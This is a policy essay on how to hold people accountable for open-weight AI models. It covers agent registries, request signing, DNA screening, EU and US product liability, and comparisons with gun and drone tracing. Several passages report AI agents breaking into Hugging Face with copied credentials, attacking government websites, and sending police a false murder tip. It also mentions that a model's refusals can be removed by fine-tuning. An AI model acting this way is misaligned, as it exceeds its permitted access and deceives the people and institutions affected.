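An exemption based on the licence works reasonably well for Linux, but it could work badly for AI models. K3's developer is a company with staff and a hosted service, and a free licence doesn't make it less able to test a model before release. If the same wording covered hubs, a large company running one could avoid a duty to remove a file that it could easily delete. Slater draws from the California case the principle that a person's duties should depend on what that person knows and controls, and doesn't argue that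 everything open should be exempt.

By that standard, most of a developer's duties would come before release, because afterwards it can't see or stop private copies. A host can see each request, so it could have continuing duties to keep records and refuse some uses. A hub knows which files it stores but often not what they are for, so its main duty would begin when someone reports a model. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already makes a similar distinction for software. It largely leaves out free software supplied outside commercial activity, and sets lighter duties for organisations that support open-source projects without selling them.

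## Can rules be enforced where AI meets money, services and institutions?

Someone who already has a model's weights no longer needs a model hub, but may still need a bank to move money, an app store to reach customers, or a hospital to buy what they have built. deVadoss argued in IEEE Spectrum in February 2026 that governments should enforce AI rules at these points, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. Under this proposal, app stores, cloud platforms, payment providers, insurers and organizations in regulated sectors would ask who operates an AI system and require logs, with stricter duties for riskier uses.

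At this kind of checkpoint, a payment company can refuse an account to a seller who won't show who they are and what they run. To get the service, operators have to connect themselves to their models, which an investigator would normally have to do. The checkpoint doesn't find hidden models, such as one on a laptop at home, and operators can stay hidden if they do without the service. Losing a service can hurt a business, as Civitai found when payment companies pressed it over models of real people.

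Others have since made similar arguments. Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, draw on building DBOT, a group of AI agents that estimates share values. They think hard guarantees from the technology are practically impossible, and would limit how people use it instead. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing it in the most advanced models, and that developers can't manage the risk alone.

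### A hospital buys an altered model

Suppose a small company downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on radiology reports, quantizes it to 4 bits and offers it to a hospital as a tool that drafts summaries of scans. The EU's database of high-risk systems might list the company's name and the tool's purpose, but not the model it's built on. The hospital can ask the company for more information as a condition of buying the tool.

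It could begin with the tool's lineage: the name and version of the original model, every change since, who made each change and with what data, and a hash of the finished file. A good template is the "agent bill of materials" proposed by Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), which would list the models behind an AI agent, the tests run on them and the company that provides the agent. The hospital could have a testing laboratory check the seller's claim about the original model by comparing that model's weights with the tool's.

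The hospital would also need tests of the exact file it is buying, since results for the original model may no longer hold after fine-tuning and quantization. The number of test cases matters a great deal. If the tool makes no dangerous mistakes in a random sample, a common rule gives the highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of test cases

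A perfect result on 300 scans is therefore consistent with an error rate of about 1%. At that rate, a hospital that uses the tool on 40,000 scans a year could get 400 dangerous drafts. To lower the limit to 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 cases, preferably from its own scanners and patients.

After the purchase, the tool should log the time, the member of staff, the model's hash, the scan, the draft and the doctor's corrections. If the hospital discovers two years later that a patient was harmed, the log would show which version was running and whether the doctor accepted its mistake. The hospital can keep the log on its own servers, so the seller never sees the patients' data. It can also require the seller to supply a new hash and new test results before each update, which would stop the seller from swapping the model without telling the hospital.

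A large hospital could do all this, but a village clinic probably couldn't. Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed a "regulatory market" that might help. A government would set the result it wants, such as a maximum error rate, and license private firms to turn it into technical requirements. Each AI company would choose one of these firms to check its work, and a clinic could ask to see that firm's approval. Companies might pick the most lenient firm, so the government would have to keep testing the firms' methods against the results it had set.

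None of these checks applies to a doctor who pastes notes into an unapproved model on a personal laptop. The hospital can forbid this, but it can discipline the doctor only if it finds out.

### What a website can check about an agent

AI agents make the question of identity more urgent because they act through accounts and tools with little human supervision. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu cite a July 2026 report by Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. Cloudflare reported that more than half of internet traffic no longer came from humans and that requests from AI agents had grown by over 1,700%.

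Websites have mostly recognised automated visitors by the name the software gives or by its network address. Anyone can fake the name, and an address on a cloud platform may soon belong to a different customer. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a more reliable method. The agent's provider creates a secret key and publishes a matching public key at a web address. The agent signs its requests with the secret key and includes that web address. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature, which should normally expire within 24 hours. A valid signature shows that the sender either held the secret key matching a public key at that web address or copied a signed request that had not yet expired.

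The website can now recognise the same agent service on its next visit, and limit or block it. But the signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. Meunier and Major acknowledge these limits. Signing is optional, and an agent with a bad reputation can abandon one address and set up another. The method is for honest operators who want websites to recognise them. In September 2026 it was still an active draft at the IETF, the body that sets many internet standards. A related draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), proposes a "card" on which operators would publish their own description of an agent service's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests.

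### Registering agents

A person who loses money to an AI agent needs somebody to sue, so Hadfield proposes a public register of agents, like company registers. If the law makes an agent's user or developer liable for the agent's actions, the register would have to link the agent to that person or company. Private registers could help the businesses that join them, but Hadfield argues that only a public one can deal with harm to people who haven't joined.

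Agents are harder to register than companies. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that agents can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish, and that what looks like one agent may consist of several models. They use the term "thin" identity for the link from an AI's action back to a responsible human. A register would have to maintain that link through these changes, even for agents that exist for only a fraction of a second.

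Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu describe a design from a workshop of 25 specialists in August 2026. An operator would register an agent with a third party and receive a pseudonymous identifier. Websites would see the identifier, and the registry could connect it to a person or company. The operator would also file a profile with the bill of materials, the agent's purpose, and what it may do and on whose authority. A website could ignore the registration, check only that the identifier exists, or ask for parts of the profile. The design needs no new law, so businesses could start using it voluntarily.

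Suppose an agent asks a bank to send €20,000 to a new supplier. The bank could verify the signature, check with the registry that the identifier is still valid, and confirm that the person behind it is the account holder. It could then compare the payment with the agent's spending limit and, if the amount was too high, ask the customer directly. If the payment later turned out to be fraudulent, the bank would have a record naming the person behind the agent.

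An unregistered agent would fail the registry check, and the bank would refuse the payment. The bank might keep the network address but would learn nothing else about the operator. The refusal would protect the bank's customers but would not help the police find the operator.

| What the bank wants to know | Signed request | Registered identifier and profile | Agent using its owner's password |
|---|---|---|---|
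| Is this an agent? | Yes | Yes | The bank may not notice |
| Has it been here before? | Yes, if it keeps the same web address | Yes | It looks like the customer |
| Who is responsible? | Unknown | A person or company on file | Apparently the account holder |
| Which model is it running? | Unknown | Whatever the operator filed | Unknown |
| Did the owner approve this action? | Unknown | The profile gives the limits | The login makes it appear so |

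The last column is the main weakness. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, warns that an agent using a person's password looks the same as that person in every log. Its members report that private equity firms have already given AI assistants access to documents and email this way. An agent on a home computer could also log in as a person by controlling an ordinary browser. The bank would still know who holds the account, and that is often the operator. If the operator had stolen the password, the bank's records would point to the victim.

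Work on official standards has started with companies' own agents, which are the easiest to identify. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out a project at NIST, the US standards agency, to link agents to their users and record what the agents do. It leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), and in October NIST was still publishing general design principles. In Congress, Senator Mark Warner has introduced an AI AGENT Act that would create a federal framework for consumer-facing agents, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*.

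Some proposals would give operators a reason to register. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) suggests three levels of registration, with legal protections from the second up. At the highest level, the operator would post a bond, which is money set aside in case the agent causes a loss. Insurers could use the registration records to price the risk. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) describes an "A-corp", a registered company through which AI agents would hold money and computing power. Courts could seize those assets if the agents broke the law. Legislators in Argentina and Delaware are considering laws along these lines.

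These incentives should appeal to businesses that want customers. An operator who already owns a computer and wants to stay anonymous has less to gain from them, and might turn to cryptocurrency. Hadfield and colleagues warn that agents shut out of ordinary banking could also move to cryptocurrency, where users don't have to show identification and payments can't be reversed. They suggest that developers train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly tells them to use it. That could restrain an agent that acts against its owner's wishes, but it would do little to stop a criminal owner, who can give the instruction or, with an open-weight model, train the agent to stop refusing.

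### Screening orders for DNA

A dangerous biological design can't infect anyone until somebody makes it, and most laboratories buy custom DNA from specialised suppliers. A supplier that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of known dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and checks that the customer is a real laboratory with a plausible use for the material. Staff review suspicious orders and can refuse them. The screening works the same way whether the design came from a hosted model, a private one or a textbook.

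In the United States, a 2024 White House framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but it did not apply to people who spent their own money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. That deadline passed without a new version, and at the end of 2025 no federal law required all suppliers to screen. Britain's 2024 screening guidance was voluntary.

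Many suppliers screen anyway. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to screen, has estimated that they hold about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. A customer they refuse could try a supplier outside the group, buy a benchtop machine that makes DNA, or split a sequence among several suppliers so that each sees only a harmless-looking piece. An AI model might also help design a toxin that doesn't closely resemble any known one.

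Even so, DNA suppliers are one of the better places for a mandatory check. There are far fewer of them than computers that can run a model, and a customer they refuse still lacks the material. Hadfield and colleagues include biological synthesis among the activities for which an agent should have to provide more than basic identification.

### Harm that needs nobody's permission

Rules enforced through banks, insurers or DNA suppliers wouldn't stop someone from using AI to harass a former partner, because harassment doesn't require their services. A model on a gaming computer can write a hundred threatening messages, and the harasser can send them from an ordinary email account. The email company could block the account after a complaint, but to stop the first message it would have to read private mail and judge what it meant.

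Fraud by message involves a bank, but agent identifiers may not help stop it. Suppose a local model writes to a retired man in his daughter's style and asks for £2,000. He logs in himself, passes every identity check and sends the money willingly, so the bank never deals with an agent. The bank's best chance of catching the fraud is to notice something odd about the payment or the account receiving it, as it would be if a human had written the message.

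Identity checks also work only on agents that request access. The agent that broke into Hugging Face copied credentials instead. Investigators eventually traced it to OpenAI, but that is little evidence that they could trace a similar agent on a private server, whose operator might have no staff to question and no reason to keep records.

### What identity checks cost lawful users

Many people have good reasons to use AI anonymously. A journalist might run an agent at home to collect public records about a ministry, and someone with an abusive partner might use one to look for a shelter. If every website accepted only registered agents, these people would have to put their names in the kind of record they were trying to avoid.

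The workshop's design reduces this problem. Its identifiers are "pairwise", which normally means that each website receives a different one, so two websites can't match their records to follow the same person. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive data and release it only through a legal process after an agent had caused harm. But the registry could still connect people to their agents, which would make it valuable to thieves and governments. The legal process would give little protection to a journalist in a country where the government controls the courts.

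People who don't use agents could suffer too. If a website has a million human visitors a day and its software mistakes 0.5% of them for agents, it would ask 5,000 people a day to prove they are human. Websites might also admit only agents from a few companies they know, although Meunier and Major's method is open to anyone who can publish a key. That would shut out a hobbyist's harmless agent along with criminals' agents.

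Identity checks on agents reduce privacy least where customers already have to identify themselves. A bank knows its account holders, so asking which of them an agent represents reveals little more. A library catalogue or a news site has much less reason to ask. Scaling the checks to risk, as both deVadoss and the workshop propose, would protect privacy as well as save money, provided that ordinary websites don't adopt the strictest checks just because they are available.

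### Regulating large developers instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that governments should regulate the companies that develop the most advanced AI, much as they supervise banks as whole businesses, rather than start with rules on its use. The regulation might, for example, cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

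Such a company might have to report regularly on new dangerous capabilities, its tests and its precautions. The duties could also cover risks that no customer sees, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a rival stealing a training method. Regulators would not have to decide when an altered model becomes a new one, a question that has caused much difficulty in Europe. A developer might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be obvious in such a small industry.

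Their main objection to rules on use is that some dangers arise during training. A hospital or bank that buys a model usually cannot tell whether it has learned to deceive people. They also doubt that lawmakers can predict how people will use such a general technology, and warn that trying could burden a great many businesses. In early 2025, Texas considered a bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affected decisions about jobs, loans and other services. Read literally, it might have required an assessment from an employer who advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

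A law limited to a few high-risk uses could avoid the worst of that paperwork. The point about training is harder to answer, and events have since strengthened it. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes how AI companies' experiments led to cyber-attacks on Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The models had not been released to the public, so no app store or customer could have refused them. Only rules for the developers could have required safer experiments.

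For a model already on somebody's own computer, though, rules on use have the advantage. Its operator doesn't spend $1 billion a year on research, and the developer may be in another country, but a bank or a DNA supplier can at least refuse to serve that operator. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and write that they have no very good answer. Strict rules on possessing powerful models might become necessary, but they would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries.

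They are more confident about making essential services harder to attack, partly with the help of the most advanced models. These defenses don't depend on identifying which model wrote a message or who was running it. A bank that delays large first payments to a new account, for example, gives the retired man time to call his daughter.

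## Whom can the law hold to account when the operator is unknown?

A bank that delays large payments can prevent some frauds without knowing who is behind them, but when that fails, the victim usually wants someone to answer for the loss. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) describes accountability as a relationship with a forum, such as a court or a regulator, that can demand information from someone, discuss it with them and impose a penalty. Kun argues that the first two don't amount to accountability without the penalty. Ojewale and colleagues also stress the records that connect actions to people. In legal terms, accountability therefore requires an identifiable party, a duty which that party owed, evidence that the party broke it, and a body with the power to impose consequences.

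A registry entry names a model's developer. It also requires the developer to file truthfully and provides some evidence, because a court can compare what the developer filed with what the developer knew. It gives a government little power over a developer who has no business in the country. For someone who runs a private copy of the model, the entry creates no duties, provides no evidence and gives a government no power over them. That person still has legal duties, because fraud and harassment are crimes whatever tool the criminal uses, but the entry doesn't identify them.

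Accountability can be slow even when the operator is a famous company with good records. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its agent had broken into Hugging Face. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. By the end of September, OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026). *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an Anthropic research agent sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and that the company apparently found out only months later, while combing through old logs.

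### A fraud run from a home computer

In an invented case, a widow in Ghent exchanges messages for six weeks with a man who says he is an engineer on an oil rig, and then sends him €18,000. A model on a home computer wrote most of his messages. A hobbyist known only by a nickname had made the model by merging two fine-tuned versions of a 14-billion-weight open model, then quantized it to 4 bits and uploaded it to a hub. The developer of the original open model had entered that model in a registry, although most current thresholds would not have required this.

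The table shows the most that investigators could learn from each source of evidence.

| Link | Registry | Model file | Network address | Payment trail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System: what produced the messages? | Nothing, as there is no public service to list | Nothing, though chat software on the same disk may have saved the conversations | The connection behind the messaging account, with no sign of AI | Nothing |
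| Model: which model was it? | Nothing, as the hobbyist's version has no entry | The exact merged model | Nothing | Nothing |
| Origin: where did it come from? | The original developer's name, contact details and test results | Probably the original model, and perhaps both merged versions | Perhaps the connection from which the hobbyist uploaded it | Nothing, as the download was free |
| Operator: who ran it? | Nothing | Nothing, as every copy is the same | A household, or a company that hides its customers' addresses | The owner of the account that received the money |

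The police would start with the money rather than follow the links in this order, because at first they have the messages but not the file, and the messages don't prove that a machine wrote them. The money went into an account that a student had agreed to lend for €300, and it left within an hour. People who pass on stolen money like this are called money mules. In a 2023 operation, Europol and its partners identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters, or about 23 mules for each recruiter. Many investigations probably get no further than the mule.

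The messaging company might provide a network address. Internet providers often share one address among many customers, so the police would also need the exact time and port number, and the provider would need to have kept a record of which customer was using that port. If the fraudster used a VPN, a service that hides its customers' addresses, and the VPN company kept no logs, the police could not identify the fraudster this way.

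Suppose the police are lucky, and the student's phone leads them to the fraudster, whose computer they seize. They now have the operator but know nothing about the model. They may not need to, because the saved conversations and payments could be enough to convict. If they examine the model file, its hash will match nothing in the registry, but comparing its weights with those of known models would probably identify the original, unless someone had disguised the weights.

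The registry then gives the police a contact at the company that trained the original model, and the filed test results may show that someone has since removed the model's refusals. To identify that person, the police would have to ask the hub, which may have only the nickname and a disposable email address.

So the registry helps late, and with the question of whether anyone besides the fraudster has to pay. The fraud charge doesn't depend on that question, but the widow may care more about it because the fraudster has spent her money.

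### Could the widow sue the original developer?

The most relevant new law in Europe is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful, and it counts software as a product. It covers products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026, and each member state has to write it into national law. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) found that Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so and that eight other countries had published bills.

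The widow's claim would fail because her €18,000 loss was purely financial. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data. Its recitals, the explanatory notes before the legal text, exclude "pure economic loss", which means losing money without any such damage. If the fraud left her with diagnosed depression, she could claim for the illness, including treatment and lost income, but she would still have to show that the model was defective.

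A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can reasonably expect. A model that can write affectionate letters doesn't obviously fail that test. The developer also has a defence if the defect probably arose after the product left its control, for example because a stranger stripped out the model's refusals. But if the original model was already defective and the defect contributed to the injury, the developer is liable in full, even if a criminal was also involved.

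Open-weight developers may avoid the directive, because it doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A student who shares weights as a hobby is therefore exempt. A company's position is less certain, because free supply can still be commercial. Alibaba gives Qwen away but also sells access to Qwen models, so a claimant could argue that the free weights advertise the paid service. The recitals also describe open-source licences as ones that let anyone run, change and share the software, so a licence that forbids certain uses, as Gemma's does, might not qualify. Courts will have to settle both points. They will also have to decide whether a bare file of weights is software at all, because information is not a product under the recitals.

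The start date of the new rules will matter for years. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November 2026, before that date, so a claim over the original release would probably fall under the 1985 rules, which never made clear whether software was a product. A company that builds a new product on Kimi and sells it in 2027 will be liable under the new rules.

Where the directive applies, a court can order a known developer to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. If the developer refuses, the court must presume a defect unless the developer can prove otherwise. Victims normally have three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Claims normally expire altogether after ten years, and a public registry could help victims find the company before then.

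The widow could also sue for negligence under national law, though countries differ on when a careless person must pay for purely financial loss. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive, which would have made such claims easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for the directive's return. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Her answer is weak for the widow, because the AI Act regulates what companies must do and doesn't give the widow a claim for compensation.

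### American proposals for strict liability

American victims mostly rely on state law, which lets them sue for negligence or for a defective product. The widow would face similar problems in an American court. Many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, and a court may decide that the fraudster's crime, not the developer's conduct, was the legal cause of her loss.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal right to sue. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, developers would be liable for defective designs, failing to warn users and breaking express promises about a product. Contract terms that waive a victim's rights would have no effect. Congress has not passed the bill.

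Others want strict liability, under which victims don't have to prove that the developer was careless. Porcaro argues that American courts could already apply their rules for ultrahazardous activities, such as blasting, to advanced AI. Kahn gives the example of a tiger, whose owner must pay if it hurts someone, however good the cage was. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman has suggested a related framework for companies whose models can carry out cyber-attacks on their own.

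The main objection to strict liability for open weights is that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, as Khawam describes. The owner of a tiger can build a stronger cage, but a developer could be certain of avoiding strict liability only by not publishing. Kahn lists possible damage to open-source AI among the idea's drawbacks. A supporter could reply that developers should not publish a model that might help someone make a virus, but it would be a serious loss if they also withheld a model that helps people write letters.

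A narrower rule would hold developers liable for carelessly releasing a model. A court would ask what the developer knew at release, what a competent test would have found, and whether the danger was serious enough to justify waiting. Registry entries would be valuable evidence because they would record what the developer told the government at the time. A developer that filed reassuring results and withheld alarming ones would have trouble explaining why.

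### The hobbyist and the hub

Under the EU directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, counts as its new manufacturer. If no product-safety rule sets a threshold, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's performance or purpose in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates or increases a danger. Unlike the one-third rule in the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, this test doesn't depend on computing power, so removing a model's refusals might well make the modifier liable for injuries. A defendant could argue that the AI Act already sets that threshold, and no court has decided whether it does.

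In the United States, the proposed AI LEAD Act would also treat a deployer (a business or person who puts an AI system to use) as a developer if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Dean Ball has drafted a model statute under which anyone who fine-tunes a model, or otherwise substantially modifies its weights, is the developer of the new version. Merging models would probably count as substantial modification too.

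These definitions make sense for a company that sells an altered model, but they are less useful against the hobbyist in the fraud case, who earned nothing and used a nickname. The hobbyist may also have meant no harm. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that well-meaning people can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often miss the change. A court would find it hard to call such a hobbyist careless unless ordinary hobbyists were expected to run better tests than the standard ones.

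Under the EU directive, a victim who can't identify a responsible company in the EU can ask the distributor to name one, or to name whoever supplied the product. A distributor who can't do so within a month becomes liable. The rule also applies to some online marketplaces where consumers buy from traders, so shops and marketplaces have a reason to know their suppliers before anything goes wrong. According to Freeman and colleagues, Denmark's draft law goes further and makes distributors pay unless they can show that neither they nor anyone earlier in the supply chain was careless.

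A free model hub is probably outside the one-month rule, because the recitals say that putting open-source software on an open repository doesn't count as supplying it to the market unless it's done commercially. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, protects sites that store other people's files from liability unless they know that something is illegal and fail to act. In the United States, a hub could invoke Section 230, which prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post, although it isn't clear that this covers AI models. The Supreme Court also held in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) that a company doesn't aid a terrorist attack merely by offering the attackers the same service it offers everyone else.

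The main argument against making hubs liable is that they can't tell a fraudster's model from a novelist's by looking at the file. An American host that runs the model for customers knows more, and might be held liable in place of a developer who has disappeared. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the AI LEAD Act would let victims pursue a deployer if the developer was bankrupt or beyond a court's reach. That could matter for American companies that build on Chinese models.

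### When a licence is the only rule

Licences can forbid uses that the law allows, or that a foreign government encourages. Meta's Llama licence, for example, prohibited military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at People's Liberation Army institutes, had built a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT from an early Llama model. Meta said the army had no permission to use its models. Özcan and colleagues treat the allegation as evidence that such terms are hard to enforce.

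This case had almost everything needed for accountability. The researchers had put their names and institutes on a paper describing the tool, so nobody had to trace them, and they had apparently broken a duty set out in the licence. But Meta had no realistic way to make a Chinese military institute obey an American court and couldn't take the weights back, so a registry entry for Llama would have made no difference.

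Licences are also weak because normally only the company that granted them can enforce them. If the licence for the model in the Ghent case banned fraud, the developer could sue the fraudster for breaking it. The widow probably couldn't, because she isn't a party to the licence. The developer would have to pay to sue somebody who has no money, and most of the benefit would go to other people.

### The operator, once found

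Once the police have found the fraudster, the law is straightforward. Fraud is a crime in every EU country, and American prosecutors can use the federal wire fraud statute, which carries up to 20 years in prison. These laws apply whether or not the messages came from a model.

Liability for hacking by AI agents is less settled, because an agent may do something its operator never intended. Kovacs reports that Anthropic regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, as Graham reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, the senators think liability would give AI companies a stronger reason to prevent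 such attacks. That works because companies expect to be found, but a person running an agent on a private server may not expect to be.

Victims can sometimes be compensated even if nobody finds the culprit. Since October 2024, British banks have normally had to refund up to £85,000 to people whom fraudsters trick into sending a payment within the country, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. Under a rule like that, the widow could get her money back even if the police never identified anyone beyond the student. The banks would also have a reason to watch for mule accounts. But nobody would have held the fraudster to account, and the fraudster could start writing to someone else.

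### How well do gun tracing and drone registration work?

Governments have long traced dangerous objects to their owners. In the United States, federal law forbids a general register of gun owners, so the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) uses business records. The police provide a serial number, the manufacturer names a wholesaler, the wholesaler names a shop, and the shop looks up the first buyer.

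ATF traced about 1.9 million guns that police had recovered in the United States between 2017 and 2021, and it identified a buyer for about 77% of them even though it has no central register. When police also knew who last had the gun, that person was the original buyer in only about one case in eight. The rest had been sold, lent or stolen, and federal law doesn't require a record of most sales between private individuals. The first buyer can still give investigators a lead.

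Guns that people make at home, from kits or with 3D printers, usually have no serial number. ATF received about 45,000 suspected home-made guns for tracing between 2016 and 2021 and managed to identify a buyer for 445:

445 ÷ 45,000 ≈ 1%

The number of privately made guns that police submitted for tracing each year rose from 1,629 in 2017 to 27,490 in 2023, partly because police got better at recognising and reporting them. Tracing found a buyer for three guns in four, but for about one in a hundred of those made outside the licensed trade. In 2022 ATF extended the rules on serial numbers to many gun kits, and the Supreme Court upheld that change in March 2025.

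Drones have both a register and a live signal. Owners in the United States must register most drones with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Since March 2024 they have also risked a fine if a drone that needs registration doesn't broadcast its identity, its position and that of its controller or take-off point. Anyone nearby can pick up the signal with a suitable phone, but only the authorities can match it to a name. Federal agencies counted over a million registered drones in December 2024. Drones under 250 grams that people fly for fun need neither registration nor a signal.

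No official success rate like ATF's seems to exist for drones. The nearest thing to a large test came in late 2024, when people in New Jersey and nearby states reported mysterious lights in the sky. The FBI received more than 5,000 tips, and about 100 of them, or 2%, led to further investigation. The agencies concluded that people had seen a mixture of lawful drones, ordinary aircraft and stars. Drone registration can't help much with sightings of stars, so the 2% reflects the quality of the tips more than how well registration works. In June 2024, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found more specific problems. Local police often knew little about the signals, and the FAA had not finished a system for looking up the owners quickly.

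A model registry doesn't trace as far as either of these. Gun tracing follows a gun from its manufacturer to its first buyer, while a registry entry identifies only the model's developer, which is like knowing the manufacturer's name usually stamped on a gun. To trace a model as far as ATF traces a gun, a government would need a record of everyone who downloaded the weights, which would reduce their privacy.

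The biggest difference is the cost of a copy. Someone who makes guns at home has to buy parts and spend hours on each one, and gives up the gun when they sell it. A 14-billion-weight model at 4 bits takes up about 7 GB, which an ordinary 100-megabit connection can send in:

7 × 8,000 megabits ÷ 100 megabits per second = 560 seconds, or just over nine minutes

Someone who sends a copy of a model to another person still has the model. The copies are identical and have no serial numbers, so private copies, like home-made guns, can't be traced that way. Police who confiscate a gun take it out of circulation, but seizing a laptop with a copy of Llama leaves all the other copies in place.

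The comparison with drones fails for a different reason. People on the ground can see a drone that sends no identifying signal, and they can report it. They can't see a model running on a private computer, so nobody notices that it should have been registered.

### Do registries give false assurance?

Critics can use these figures to argue that registration burdens honest people and misses everyone else. Their usual example is Canada's register of rifles and shotguns. The government expected it to cost taxpayers about C$2 million after fees, but in 2002 the country's auditor general reported that the wider firearms programme would cost more than C$1 billion by 2005. Parliament abolished the register in 2012. Most of the trouble came from processing millions of owners and guns. A register of a few hundred AI developers would be far cheaper, but one that tried to include everybody with a copy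 of Qwen could easily run into the same trouble.

A more serious objection is that a register might make people feel safer than they are. The hobbyist in the Ghent case could truthfully write that the merged model descends from a registered one, and a careless reader might take that as a sign of approval. Similarly, a minister with a complete list of frontier developers may feel less pressure to pay for fraud investigators or DNA screening, even though the list does nothing about a model on a gaming computer.

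Supporters of registration argue, with good reason, that it makes developers easier to hold to account. A company that has filed its name, test results and emergency contact can't later claim that it had never heard of the rules or that nobody knew whom to ask. Registration also gives prosecutors an offence that is easy to prove, which is failing to register. American drone owners who don't register when required risk civil penalties of up to $27,500, or even prison. As with unfiled chatbots in China, the government doesn't have to prove any harm. The same approach would work against a company that sold access to an unregistered frontier model, since a court would only need evidence of the model, the sale and the missing registration.

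The criticism that registration gives false assurance is stronger when governments present registration as an answer to private misuse than when they present it as a way to supervise developers. Much of the risk would disappear if each entry's public page stated that registration is not a safety certificate and doesn't cover altered copies. This statement would be easy to add, but it wouldn't help people who never look at the page.

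Making home users register would not close the gap, even if a government could process the forms. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the constitutional right against self-incrimination was a full defence to a charge of possessing an unregistered sawn-off shotgun. The law mostly required registration from people who had already broken other gun rules, so registering would have meant confessing. Congress then rewrote the law to stop prosecutors from using owners' registration filings as evidence of earlier crimes, and the Court accepted the new version in 1971. A law that made fraudsters register their models might need similar protection. Companies can't claim the right against self-incrimination, so registration would be easiest to enforce against the developers that governments can already find.
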